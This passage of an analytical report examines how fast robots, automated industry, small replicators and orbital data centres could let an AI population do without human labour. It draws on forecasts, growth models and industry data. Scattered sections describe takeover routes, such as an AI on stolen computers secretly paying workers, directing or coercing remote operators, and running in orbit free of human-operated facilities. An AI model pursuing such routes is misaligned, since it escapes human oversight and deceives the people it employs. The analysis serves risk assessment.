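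Speed remains a serious weakness. Successful trials on the real arm took 280 seconds on average, including 211 seconds when the arm was idle while the model reasoned. The two specialised models took about a minute or less when they succeeded. Bagherieh and colleagues call their own method "not yet practical", though they expect falling AI costs and better software to make it faster.

Reliability may take longer. Lee pointed out that ten years ago Waymo's self-driving software already handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. The Apple group's trials succeeded 96.3% of the time. At that rate, a repair that needed 50 such tasks in a row, with no second attempts, would succeed about 15% of the time. If each task succeeded 99.9% of the time, the whole repair would succeed about 95% of the time. Robots can often retry a failed task, but some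 errors, such as snapping a bolt, rule out a second attempt.

The twelve real-world tasks involved putting, pouring, pushing and stacking, and none required a tight fit. Robots do much worse at the precise work that makes up most assembly and repair. In *X2Real* (2026), models often completed the early steps of driving a screw or plugging in a charger but almost never finished. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026) tested five models on simulated factory tasks, with 360 attempts each, and every attempt failed. These models were trained specially for robots, and the Apple group's method beat models of that kind, so a general model might already do better.

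Precise work also depends on touch. Lee noted that the human hand is full of touch sensors, and that picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Collier cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they have no such data to train robots on. Others reply that robots could use different senses instead, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

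New sensing gloves partly answer Brooks. *Tactus* (Guan, Granberry and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta glove that has 47 touch sensors knitted into thin fabric and tracks the position of every finger joint. It can reliably detect forces as small as 0.59 newtons, about the weight of a 60-gram object. That is better than the two commercial gloves tested, but a human fingertip can feel far lighter contact. The sensors also lose about 3% of their range each time someone puts the glove on and takes it off. *TouchScale* (2026) has recorded 500 hours of people's sight and touch, using gloves with 880 sensing points each. Such recordings will help most once robot hands can feel comparable detail.

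Lee himself suggested redesigning the world's machines with bigger knobs to make up for robots' poor hands. That would be a vast job in the present economy, but an industry designed for robots from the start could adopt such designs much more cheaply.

### Wear and repair

Lee's other objection to present robots is that they break. He contrasts the human body, which can work for decades and heals its own cuts, with a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. He argues that a robot will never be worth buying if a motor in its elbow wears out every week.

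The best evidence comes from robot manufacturers, who choose what to publish. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month trial at a car plant in South Carolina, where the Figure 02 humanoid placed sheet-metal parts on a welding fixture. The robot ran for more than 1,250 hours, equal to about eight months of a full-time job, and loaded more than 90,000 parts, or about 72 an hour. The target was three parts every 84 seconds, or 129 an hour, although some of the shortfall may be due to time spent waiting for the line. The forearm failed more often than any other component, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model.

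Figure also aimed for more than 99% correct placement and no human interventions during a shift, but it did not publish the rates it achieved or how long the robot ran between repairs. BMW Group was satisfied enough to plan a second use, in which Figure 03 will put parts in order for the assembly line.

Other makers report higher reliability on simple work. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that a G2 robot from the Chinese company AgiBot loaded and unloaded test stations on a tablet production line for 140 hours without a break, with a 99.9% success rate. At the line's 310 units an hour, that still means a failure about every three hours. Fastening parts is harder. Two humanoids at a Xiaomi car factory fitted nuts correctly 90.2% of the time over three hours, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*. Agility Robotics has logged 65,000 hours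 across all its Digit robots, but this total doesn't show how long any one robot lasted.

People still repair the robots. Figure is expanding its service operation as its fleet grows, with procedures for upgrades and recalls. As long as the number of technicians grows in proportion to the number of robots, robots have changed the kind of work people do without removing the need for human labour.

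Even so, Lee's standard is stricter in one respect than the threshold requires. A company will buy a robot only if it costs less than a worker, whereas robots without human competitors would only have to satisfy the inequality above. Lee nearly made this point when he said that an AI needing just a thousand bodies could manage with humanoids that broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. Commercial viability still matters before the threshold is reached, because companies will not build millions of robots that nobody wants to buy.

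### Scattered jobs

Better robots do not necessarily remove people from an industry. Lee argues that for most tasks, a simple machine that does 90% of the job is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, and a person can carry the parts to it. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire someone for the rest, and then expand the whole operation.

Factories have followed this pattern so far. Their stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025 to a record 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). At that rate, the stock doubles about every eight years. Yet the world's factories have only 152 robots for every 10,000 employees, or one for every 66. Even South Korea, which has the highest density, has about nine employees for each robot.

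Humanoids matter because they might take over the last few per cent of the work, but few of them do such work yet. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) found that more than 60% of humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Another 19% greeted or served the public, 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. That leaves at most about 3% for everything else, including mining, construction and machine repair. TechNode (2026) reported a different survey in which industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%, but "commercial" could include robots hired to perform.

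The Apple experiments give some support to Cotra's view that general-purpose robots will take over many of these jobs together. The software ran unchanged on one-armed, two-armed and mobile robots, and the model generated its own methods for each task. The tests took place on tables and in kitchens, so they are much weaker evidence that robots could work in a flooded mine.

### From a working prototype to millions of robots

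Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that robot bodies were as good as human ones and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is predictable once it has properly begun, but he did not think one could predict how quickly robots will become easy to repair. He would allow 10 to 20 years to get from the first prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots.

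Suppose output starts at P₀ robots a year and doubles every d years. The time it takes to reach P robots a year is

t = d × log₂(P / P₀).

If humanoid robot output starts at 20,000 a year and doubles every year, it reaches 100 million a year in 12.3 years. Output is already higher than 20,000. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, or more than 64,000 a year. Starting from 64,000, output would reach 100 million a year in 10.6 years at the same growth rate.

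The number of robots in use also depends on how long each one lasts. If every robot works for L years, the number in use is

N = P × (d / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−L/d)).

| Doubling time | Years to an output of 100 million a year, from 20,000 | The same, from 64,000 | Years to 100 million in use if each lasts 1 year, from 64,000 | The same, if each lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.1 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
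| 1 year | 12.3 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| 2 years | 24.6 | 21.2 | 21.7 | 18.3 |
| 3 years | 36.9 | 31.8 | 32.3 | 25.9 |

The doubling time matters far more than the starting count, because an error of a factor of two in the count moves the projected date by only one doubling time. Counts of humanoids vary widely, partly because there is no agreed definition. For the first half of 2026, TechNode reported 19,100 worldwide and Counterpoint reported more than 22,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes an industry report that gave more than 40,000 for China alone.

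A robot's lifetime makes little difference while output is growing quickly, because most of the robots are new, but it matters much more once growth stops. Keeping 100 million robots in use takes 10 million replacements a year if each lasts ten years, and 100 million if each lasts one. If they lasted a week and nobody could repair them, it would take 5.2 billion a year.

Recent growth has been faster than one doubling a year. Counterpoint expects shipments in 2026 to be 210% higher than in 2025, a doubling about every seven months. Forecasters expect growth to slow. The survey that TechNode reported projects 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, a doubling time of about 16 months. At that pace, output would reach 100 million a year in about 14 years.

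The answer also depends on how many robots an AI population needs. Cotra speaks of "millions of bodies", not hundreds of millions. If production doubled every year and each robot lasted ten years, 10 million would be in use in less than seven years. Her ten-year forecast is therefore compatible with current production, provided that robots become capable of the work within the next few years. Lee's 10 to 20 years start only when somebody builds the right prototype. Nobody has done so yet, and he thinks most robots made today are the wrong product.

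Manufacturers' experience gives some support to both of them. In *Ramping Figure 03 Production*, Figure reports going from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, so a single factory can increase output very quickly. More than 80% of its robots pass their final test first time. AgiBot, which had built 20,000 humanoids by September, takes a view closer to Lee's. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), it called building a prototype, designing for mass production and setting up long-term maintenance "entirely separate challenges". Tesla wants to make a million Optimus humanoids a year, but in October its chief executive, Elon Musk, moved customer deliveries to late 2027 and blamed problems with the hands, durability and AI, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026).

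Robots do little of this manufacturing themselves. When Figure opened its factory, it planned for humanoids to help with assembly and logistics, according to Inspenet's *Figure AI launches BotQ, the factory where 12,000 robots will be built*. Figure's later production report describes more than 150 workstations and hundreds of outside suppliers. Its list of jobs for the finished robots includes research, data collection, housework trials and the development of commercial uses, but not assembling more robots.

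### People directed by AI

An AI system might not need to wait for robots if it could direct people through cameras and earpieces. Problems with grippers, touch sensors or elbow motors would then not matter. The system would need enough practical knowledge to direct the work, and people willing to do it.

Lee hopes that people would refuse to live in a society run this way. A smaller version would need much less consent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in *Import AI 480* (2026) that an AI system running on stolen computers could pay people to wear gloves like Meta's. It could correct their movements as they worked. The recordings would help it train robots, so each paid job would make the next one a little easier to automate. People who accept such work one task at a time might never learn who employs them.

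Remote control would also change how many workers are needed. Chen and colleagues' experts could do every task by steering a robot, and in principle an operator can do that from another continent. Each mine would need a robot on site, but one group of operators could serve many mines. This weakens Lee's argument that scattered jobs require a large workforce. It also makes coercion easier, since operators in a few buildings are easier to control than workers on every continent. A person or another robot would still have to go to the mine when the first robot broke.

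### What to look for by 2029

Cotra and Lee gave overlapping answers when asked what would change their minds within two or three years. Cotra wants to see graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids companies make. She would also ask whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which usually falls with experience, rather than not knowing how to build one. Lee will watch the number of humanoids, their cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in numbers would persuade him that he was wrong, even if the robots were mediocre.

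Lee and Cotra disagree about specialised machines. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, Lee would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra would count any automation of chipmaking and power generation as progress, whatever shape the robots took.

Shipments alone are a poor measure of whether robots can replace human labour while most humanoids are used to entertain people, greet visitors or collect data. Cotra's forecast would look considerably stronger if general AI models learned to fasten screws and fit connectors on real machines at a worker's pace, and if most new humanoids went to paid industrial jobs. Lee's would look stronger if robots were still mainly loading and carrying in 2029, or if models still needed minutes of processing for a task that takes a person seconds.

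The most useful measure would be how many hours of human work each hour of robot work requires, including repairs, rescues and remote control. Manufacturers already record most of this for their own use. If the ratio fell tenfold in ordinary factories by 2029, Lee's estimate of fifty years would be hard to defend. If it barely changed while the number of robots grew tenfold, the industry would need almost ten times as many people to support them, and Cotra's estimate of ten years would look much too short.

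## Estimating how fast automated industry could grow

Once machines can do all of an industry's work, its growth depends on how quickly its equipment can make more equipment. Today the supply of workers keeps growth below that rate, because a country that doubled its factories would not have the workers to staff the new ones. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make the machines that staff them, nearly all output could go into expansion.

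Let P/K be the number of new machines made each year for every machine in use, and w the share of machines that wears out each year. The growth rate g and the doubling time d are then

g = P/K − w and d = ln 2 / g.

A doubling time of one year requires a g of 0.69. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, every 100 machines have to make new ones at a rate of 79 a year. Small differences in doubling time have very large effects:

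| Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Time to grow from 1% of the human economy to the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 3.2 times | 40 years |
| 2 years | 32 times | 13 years |
| 1 year | 1,024 times | 6.6 years |
| 6 months | about a million times | 3.3 years |
| 5 weeks | more than the Earth could hold | 8 months |

The last column assumes the human economy stays the same size and gives a rough idea of how long people would have to react. The six-year figure is how long the world's stock of robots most recently took to double, according to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). At its 2025 growth rate, the stock of industrial robots would take about eight years to double.

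### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote that paper for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They call it a rough research note. They expect growth to come in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Workers might become twice as productive, better-run firms might produce three times as much, and the number of manual workers might double as office jobs disappear. Together these would multiply output by 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about ten. This gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots, and in the third, very small machines take over the work.

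Davidson and Hadshar base their starting figure for the second stage on two calculations. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that output were new capital, they could reproduce the original stock in about two years. Compounding would shorten this to about 1.4 years, since the new capital would also produce, although wear would lengthen it. Davidson and Hadshar think that very capable AI management could cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

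The other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would repay that in five months. But that price applies only if the factory already exists, and an industry that doubled so quickly would constantly have to build new ones. Allowing for this, Davidson and Hadshar again arrive at about a year, though they trust this method less. Their appendix ends with a more cautious estimate, "on the order of a few years", so one year is the fast end of what they support.

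Davidson and Hadshar expect doubling times to shorten as manufacturers learn. In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a steady proportion each time total production doubles. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Based on studies of other industries, they estimate that halving the cost would take between one and five doublings of the robot stock. For the economy as a whole, the figure is three doublings.

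Suppose the first doubling takes d years and the growth rate doubles after every n doublings. The total time is then

n × d × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …),

which never exceeds 2nd. With n = 3 and d = 1, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. That is 512 times as many robots in 5.25 years. Taken literally, the formula gives an infinite number of robots after six years, so something has to stop the learning.

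Davidson and Hadshar estimate where the fall in doubling time would stop in two ways. First, they compare robots with animals. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. Second, they calculate how many robots the Earth could power. If 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth powered robots as efficient as human bodies, at 100 watts each, there could be 10¹⁴ of them, a billion times the number of humanoids people had built. Reaching that number would take about 30 doublings, by which time the doubling time would have fallen from a year to under nine hours if n = 3, or to less than a second if n = 1.

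A doubling time of less than a second is impossible, so this extrapolation is weak evidence. Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of days or weeks on the comparison with animals. They also warn that some other kind of equipment might improve more slowly than robots and limit overall growth.

### Binder's method

Identifying which equipment might do that requires tracking every industry's purchases. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) tracks them using input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to forecast American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

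A toy economy shows how the calculation works. It has only machine factories and power stations, and both consist entirely of identical machines. Making one machine a year ties up half a machine in a factory and uses one unit of energy. Supplying one unit of energy a year ties up three-quarters of a machine in a power station. Each machine made per year therefore ties up 1.25 machines in all. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year,

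g = 1 / (0.5 + 0.75) − 0.1 = 0.7 a year,

and the economy doubles in just under a year. It can keep this up only with 40% of its machines in factories and 60% in power stations. With more factories it would run short of energy, and with more power stations it would make fewer machines.

Now suppose people built this economy mainly to supply their homes. It has 1,000 machines, 900 in power stations and 100 in factories. The factories make 200 machines a year, and 100 of those replace worn-out ones. The economy therefore starts out growing at 10% a year instead of 70%, even though its technology is the same. Its growth speeds up only as it builds more factories.

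Binder's calculation has the same structure with 398 industries. Let x be the list of their outputs, A the goods they use up per unit of output, D the goods that replace worn-out equipment, and C the equipment they need in place. If everything left over becomes new equipment,

x = Ax + Dx + gCx.

Only one mix of industries lets every output grow at the same rate g, and that rate is the fastest the economy can sustain. John von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine, also worked out how to find that rate.

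Binder assumes that AI and robots can do every job but that production otherwise uses 2017 American methods. Each row of the table adds a complication to those above it and shows the resulting doubling time in years.

| Complication added | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, with maintenance stops | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
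| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New equipment takes time to become useful | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The cost of robots has little effect on the estimated growth rate. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that works round the clock and replaces about four employees, and a $425,000 share of a data centre that replaces about 130. In the fastest-growing economy, robot-making would be 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, while construction and machinery together would be more than a third. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time at present working hours would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1. Data for 17 other rich countries mostly give doubling times of one to two years.

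The assumption about computing is much less certain than the data on steel. It relies on an estimate of how much processing would match a human brain, and plausible estimates vary by a factor of 10,000. Replying to readers as djbinder, Binder agreed that growth could be much slower if computing cost 1,000 times more, but he expected the cost to fall before long.

A further weakness is that Binder's model economy has no foreign trade and makes every product by the methods of the matching American industry, even though American industry buys many of its chips and chipmaking machines from abroad. In effect, he assumes closure. He doubts that chips would be a bottleneck, because they are a small part of the equipment and the economy could build more chip plants to make up for long production times. But he says he has not looked into this in detail, and that the problem might not show in the tables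 if they count chipmaking within a larger industry. His results are therefore good evidence of how fast a complete industry could grow, but little evidence of how hard it would be to complete one.

### Starting from today's economy

Actual economies resemble the toy economy with 900 power stations. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output but would make up 17.1% in Binder's fastest-growing mix, and primary metals would rise from 0.6% to 6.7%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the quickest route from the current mix to the fastest-growing one without letting people's consumption fall below its present level.

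Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the economy makes so little of them now. Energy is the slowest important industry to double, since it is already large and new power stations need a lot of equipment. Energy output takes 2.4 years to double if plants run day and night and there are no construction delays. If new equipment takes half a year to become useful and people save half of all income, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3 years. With a one-year delay and 30% savings, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

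Binder estimates that an economy that reinvests half its output eventually doubles every 20 months. If the first two doublings take 4.3 and 2.3 years and later ones follow that pace, energy output ten years after full automation would be about 16 times today's level, compared with 1,024 times if it had doubled every year.

Ten years after full automation may also be a long way off. Binder counts from the point when robots can already do all the work. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years, while Lee expects it in about fifty. Binder's model has tens of millions of robots in use after about four years, but the robot industry's growth counts as progress towards that point only if its robots can do the jobs.

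An automated sector could grow before the whole economy changes. Binder also considers investors who build a fully automated sector and reinvest everything it makes. If they put in 13% of national output each year, the sector would match the rest of the economy in about five years. If they put in 0.1%, it would take about twelve. Investing less than a hundredth as much delays the sector by only about seven years, because its own growth soon outweighs what investors add. This matters for anyone hoping to contain such an industry by keeping it small, though the calculation again assumes that even a small sector can make everything it needs.

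Binder's growth rates could also be too low. American factories came to need more capital after 1947, as owners replaced expensive workers with machines, and the maximum growth rate their methods allowed fell by more than half. With cheap robot labour, an old steel mill that needed fifty workers but little machinery could become the better choice. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets the modelled economy choose among methods from five years. He also removes offices and other things that only human employees need, and assumes cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. His central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

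He is most confident about the offices. The savings from flimsier equipment depend on engineering that nobody has worked out part by part, and the robots and chips for the older methods still have to come from the 2017 economy.

### Construction times

Most large factories take one or two years to build, but this does not rule out an economy doubling in one year. Materials arrive throughout construction, so on average they wait only about half of the construction time before they are useful. In his main estimate, Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. If the waits were two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the doubling time would rise to about 18 months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so Binder's assumption is not extreme for ordinary factories.

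Delay is a much stronger objection to doubling times of weeks. If equipment would grow at rate a with no delay, and each new item takes τ years to become useful, the actual rate satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ).

With a delay of half a year and a = 1, the doubling time is about a year. Making the equipment ten times as productive shortens the doubling time only to about three months, whereas the same improvement with no delay would shorten it to 25 days. To grow much faster, an industry has to shorten the delay, and some of the delay is physical. Concrete has to set, furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip plant needs time to raise the share of its chips that work.

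### Ores, land and energy

Binder's model assumes that twice as many steel mills make twice as much steel, which stops being true if the ore runs out. Iron and aluminium are abundant enough for an economy ten times the present size, but copper supply is harder to expand. Mined ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now, and a tenfold expansion would lower the grade to around 0.15%. Each tonne of copper would then need roughly 3.3 times as much mining equipment as it does now. Below about 0.1%, most copper atoms are bound in ordinary minerals, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

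Mining is such a small part of the economy that higher metal costs barely change the overall growth rate, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Some minor metals have fewer substitutes. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. The same reader expected industry to use less of both as prices rose, but gold is important in electronics, so a shortage could also slow the production of chips, though not of steel.

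Oil is the clearest shortage. Enough remains to build roughly one more copy of the world's capital stock, but not four more. Coal would last much longer, but using it would do terrible damage to the climate. With nuclear power, or with solar panels and batteries, Binder finds a doubling time of about a year and a half before allowing for construction delays and consumption.

Energy payback time, the time a panel takes to generate as much energy as its manufacture consumed, also limits how fast a solar-powered economy can grow. The growth rate of the energy supply cannot exceed one divided by this time. Present panels take about a year, so an economy that ran on them could not double in less than about eight months. Binder's estimates already include the energy used to build power stations, so payback is no further objection to a doubling time of one or two years, though it does count against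 doubling in weeks with present panels. Much of a panel's material is there to help it survive decades of weather. An industry that replaced its panels every year could make them far lighter, but nobody has built a power system that way.

Land sets a limit somewhat later. Solar panels deliver about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night in a sunny place. If they covered all the land on Earth and every place were that sunny, they would supply about 300 times the energy people use now, which is a little over eight doublings. Davidson and Hadshar's 10¹⁴ robots would need even more, so the panels would have to spread over the sea. An industry that kept growing would run out of room on Earth within a few decades at most, which is one reason people are interested in growth beyond it.

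### Research and regulation

The acceleration Davidson and Hadshar describe depends on better technology, which takes experiments to develop. Adding researchers does not always help. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) cites a finding that American research productivity halves about every 13 years, so steady progress takes ever more effort. The number of AI researchers could probably grow much faster than productivity falls, but they would still have to wait for physical tests. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether a bearing lasts a year must either run it for a year or find a reliable way to age it faster.

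This objection does not apply to Binder's main estimate, which assumes no new technology after automation is complete. The estimate begins after the research needed for full automation is done. Slow experiments are therefore a reason to doubt that doubling times will shrink to weeks and to expect a later starting date, but they do not lengthen the first doublings.

Governments might also refuse permission. Binder replies that "someone would say yes," because a ban in one place would push the factories into a neighbouring country, and any country that allowed them would soon be far richer and better armed than its neighbours. This is a good argument against expecting every country to refuse for decades. It is weaker over a few years, since a newcomer would need chips and lithography machines that only a few firms make, and the countries where those firms operate could withhold them.

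### Why economists expect much less

Most economists expect AI to raise the growth rate by a few percentage points at most, according to the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder cites a Nobel laureate's well-known estimate that AI will add about 1% to American GDP over ten years, but objects that it holds AI's abilities roughly at their 2023 level. Much of the disagreement is about whether full automation will happen, which can't be settled by calculating how fast automated factories could multiply.

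Economists who assume full automation also often get startling results. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI literally bananas*, adds AGI to standard economic models as a form of labour and finds historically unprecedented effects. In a model by Restrepo, workers' share of national income falls towards zero.

The Foundation for American Innovation's essay gives reasons to expect slower growth. In the simplest explosive models, output rises in exact proportion to capital. If it rises even slightly less than that, growth eventually fades. The essay argues that diminishing returns are close to universal, and that machines lose their value when nobody wants what they make. Its author struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year, which would double the economy in under three years.

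Binder's model assumes exact proportions, so the first argument applies to it. But the diminishing returns must come from a scarce input. Ore, oil and land are the obvious candidates, and they would slow the first few doublings only moderately. Perhaps the tables omit some necessary input, such as specialists whom AI cannot replace.

The argument about demand is serious for companies, which will not build factories without customers. It is much weaker for a government that wants weapons, and it does not apply to an AI system that directs industry towards its own expansion, because the system would use the output itself. Part of the difference also comes from the units. Binder counts physical goods, and if their prices collapsed, GDP could rise much more slowly than the number of machines.

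The objection that most directly concerns self-sufficiency is that better machines are of limited use while people still have to do some of the tasks. The economists Jones and Tonetti found that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, but their existing machines had improved as fast as they really did, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

Binder answers that if people were needed for one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could rise 20-fold before labour ran short. This is right if anybody can learn the remaining work, but former lorry drivers will not help much if that work is tuning lithography machines. The economist Phil Trammell, in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, adds that a newly noticed bottleneck may stop growth later, or it may have been holding growth back all along until AI removes it.

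A comment posted with Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, fairly notes that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is. The possibility already matters for the threshold, because a complete automated industry using present methods would easily pass the growth test. Its doubling time, whether one year or three, would determine how long people had to respond.

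### Very small replicators

Davidson and Hadshar's third stage and part of Cotra's ten-year forecast involve machines far smaller than any in Binder's tables, some of which may be partly biological. Estimates of the doubling time for this route vary the most, from weeks to hours, and have the least evidence behind them.

Small machines can work faster because a cutting tool that moves at a given speed crosses a part one-fifth as long in one-fifth of the time. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Carl Feynman, the engineer who proposed the Autofac, argues that most industrial processes run N times as fast when everything is N times smaller. He names ovens and electric motors among the exceptions. After weighing the different processes, he chose N = 5, which gave him a doubling time of five weeks. Each finished part would weigh 125 times less, so the tiny factories would later have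 to build larger ones. Other parts of construction scale differently, and no one has tested the overall result on a working factory.

Living things give firmer evidence for a narrower point, that chemistry allows fast replication, since some bacteria double in hours. The fruit flies and rats in Davidson and Hadshar's comparison are weaker evidence than they seem, because they eat sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made. Like the robots in von Neumann's sea, they start from complex parts. Algae are a fairer comparison, since they grow from sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and a few minerals, and the fastest kinds also double in hours. They keep that pace only while they are sparse. Once they cover a pond, the upper layers shade the lower ones, and growth depends on how much light falls on the surface.

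Everything beyond this is conjecture. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that small replicators might multiply by instinct, then switch to building complicated machines when an AI system signals them. Biologists can make cells produce drugs and other chemicals, but no one has made a cell that builds a motor, let alone a robot. No one knows how quickly AI could close that gap, and Cotra and Lee's views range from years to decades.

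A fast replicator would also have to support the AI that directed it. A culture that doubled every five days could grow from 1% of the mass of the human economy's equipment to 100% in about 33 days, but if it made no processors, the AI would still depend on the same few chip plants. To cross the threshold by this route, the replicators would have to make chips or other computers that could run advanced AI, and nobody has shown how they could do either.

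## Assessing computing in orbit

Several companies plan to put AI chips in space long before anyone could build factories there. An orbital data centre is a group of satellites that carry AI chips and run them on their own solar power. Because the satellites need no power station or grid, an AI system running on them would not depend day to day on the people who operate those facilities on Earth.

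### How an orbital data centre works

Most designs use a dawn–dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night so that the solar panels are almost always in sunlight. A panel in this orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, according to Forethought's cost study *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (May 2026). The panel can also be lighter because it doesn't have to withstand wind or hail.

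Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, and space has no air or water to carry the heat away. A coolant takes it from the chips to large radiator panels, which give it off as infrared light. The power each square metre gives off is proportional to the fourth power of the radiator's absolute temperature. The coolant in the International Space Station's radiators leaves at about −40 °C. At 20 to 40 °C, the same area would give off 2.5 to 3.3 times as much heat. The coolant can't get much hotter than that, because AI chips slow down at about 85 °C and have to stay warmer than the coolant.

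Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) that an orbital cluster delivering one megawatt to its computers would need about 5,640 square metres of solar panels and 2,500 square metres of radiators. It would weigh 34 to 59 tonnes, not counting anything added for repairs. A major AI site on the ground uses about a thousand times as much power.

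Today's commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometres. This is far too little for training a leading model across many satellites, because the chips have to exchange results at every step. Answering users' requests is much easier, since each request is independent of the others. An AI system could therefore run in orbit well before anyone could train its successor there.

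Radiation looks manageable at the lowest altitudes. Google exposed one of its AI chips to about 20 times the dose it would receive in five years behind shielding at 550 km, and found no permanent faults.

### What has flown and what companies plan

Only small systems have flown so far. Starcloud-1, a 60 kg test satellite launched in 2025, carries an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in ground data centres. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 working satellites by May 2026 and had run Alibaba's language model Qwen3. Google's Project Suncatcher, announced in November 2025, would fly satellites carrying Google's own chips within about a kilometre of each other, where laser links might reach one or two terabits per second.

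SpaceX's plan is far larger. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave the company conditional permission for Starmind, a system of up to a million satellites. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the satellites would be 70 to 75 metres across and orbit at 500 to 1,002 km. SpaceX (2026) told the FCC in March that they would communicate almost entirely by laser, with radio as a backup. The FCC (2026) notice that opened the application for comment quotes SpaceX's description of the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the Sun's full power.

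SpaceX needs one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full constellation by 2040, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) gives the same final date. However, Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) reports that the authorisation does not specify whether SpaceX must launch all the satellites.

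The permission is weak evidence that large orbital data centres are near, because SpaceX could launch nothing for almost seven years and still comply. The later deadlines are extremely demanding. If SpaceX only just met them, it would launch about 133,000 satellites a year from 2035 to 2038 and 250,000 a year after that, compared with about 2,500 Starlink internet satellites in 2025. If Starmind satellites lasted five years, the lifetime Forethought gives for Starlinks, keeping a million of them in orbit would require 200,000 replacements a year.

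### Launch costs and Starship

Launching a kilogram into orbit cost about $1,500 in May 2026. Forethought found that the case for orbital computing depends almost entirely on how far Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, can reduce that cost. Starship has a booster and an upper stage, which carries the cargo to orbit. SpaceX wants to catch both with mechanical arms on the launch tower and fly them again.

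Suppose a booster costs B to build and flies b times, a ship costs S and flies s times, each flight costs F to operate, and the cargo weighs M kilograms. Then

cost per kilogram = (B/b + S/s + F) / M.

Forethought's figures imply that B is about $60 million, S is about $30 million, and F falls from $5 million to $2 million as operations improve. Cargo capacity falls from 200 tonnes to 150 when both stages have to return.

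| Flights per booster | Flights per ship | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $228 |
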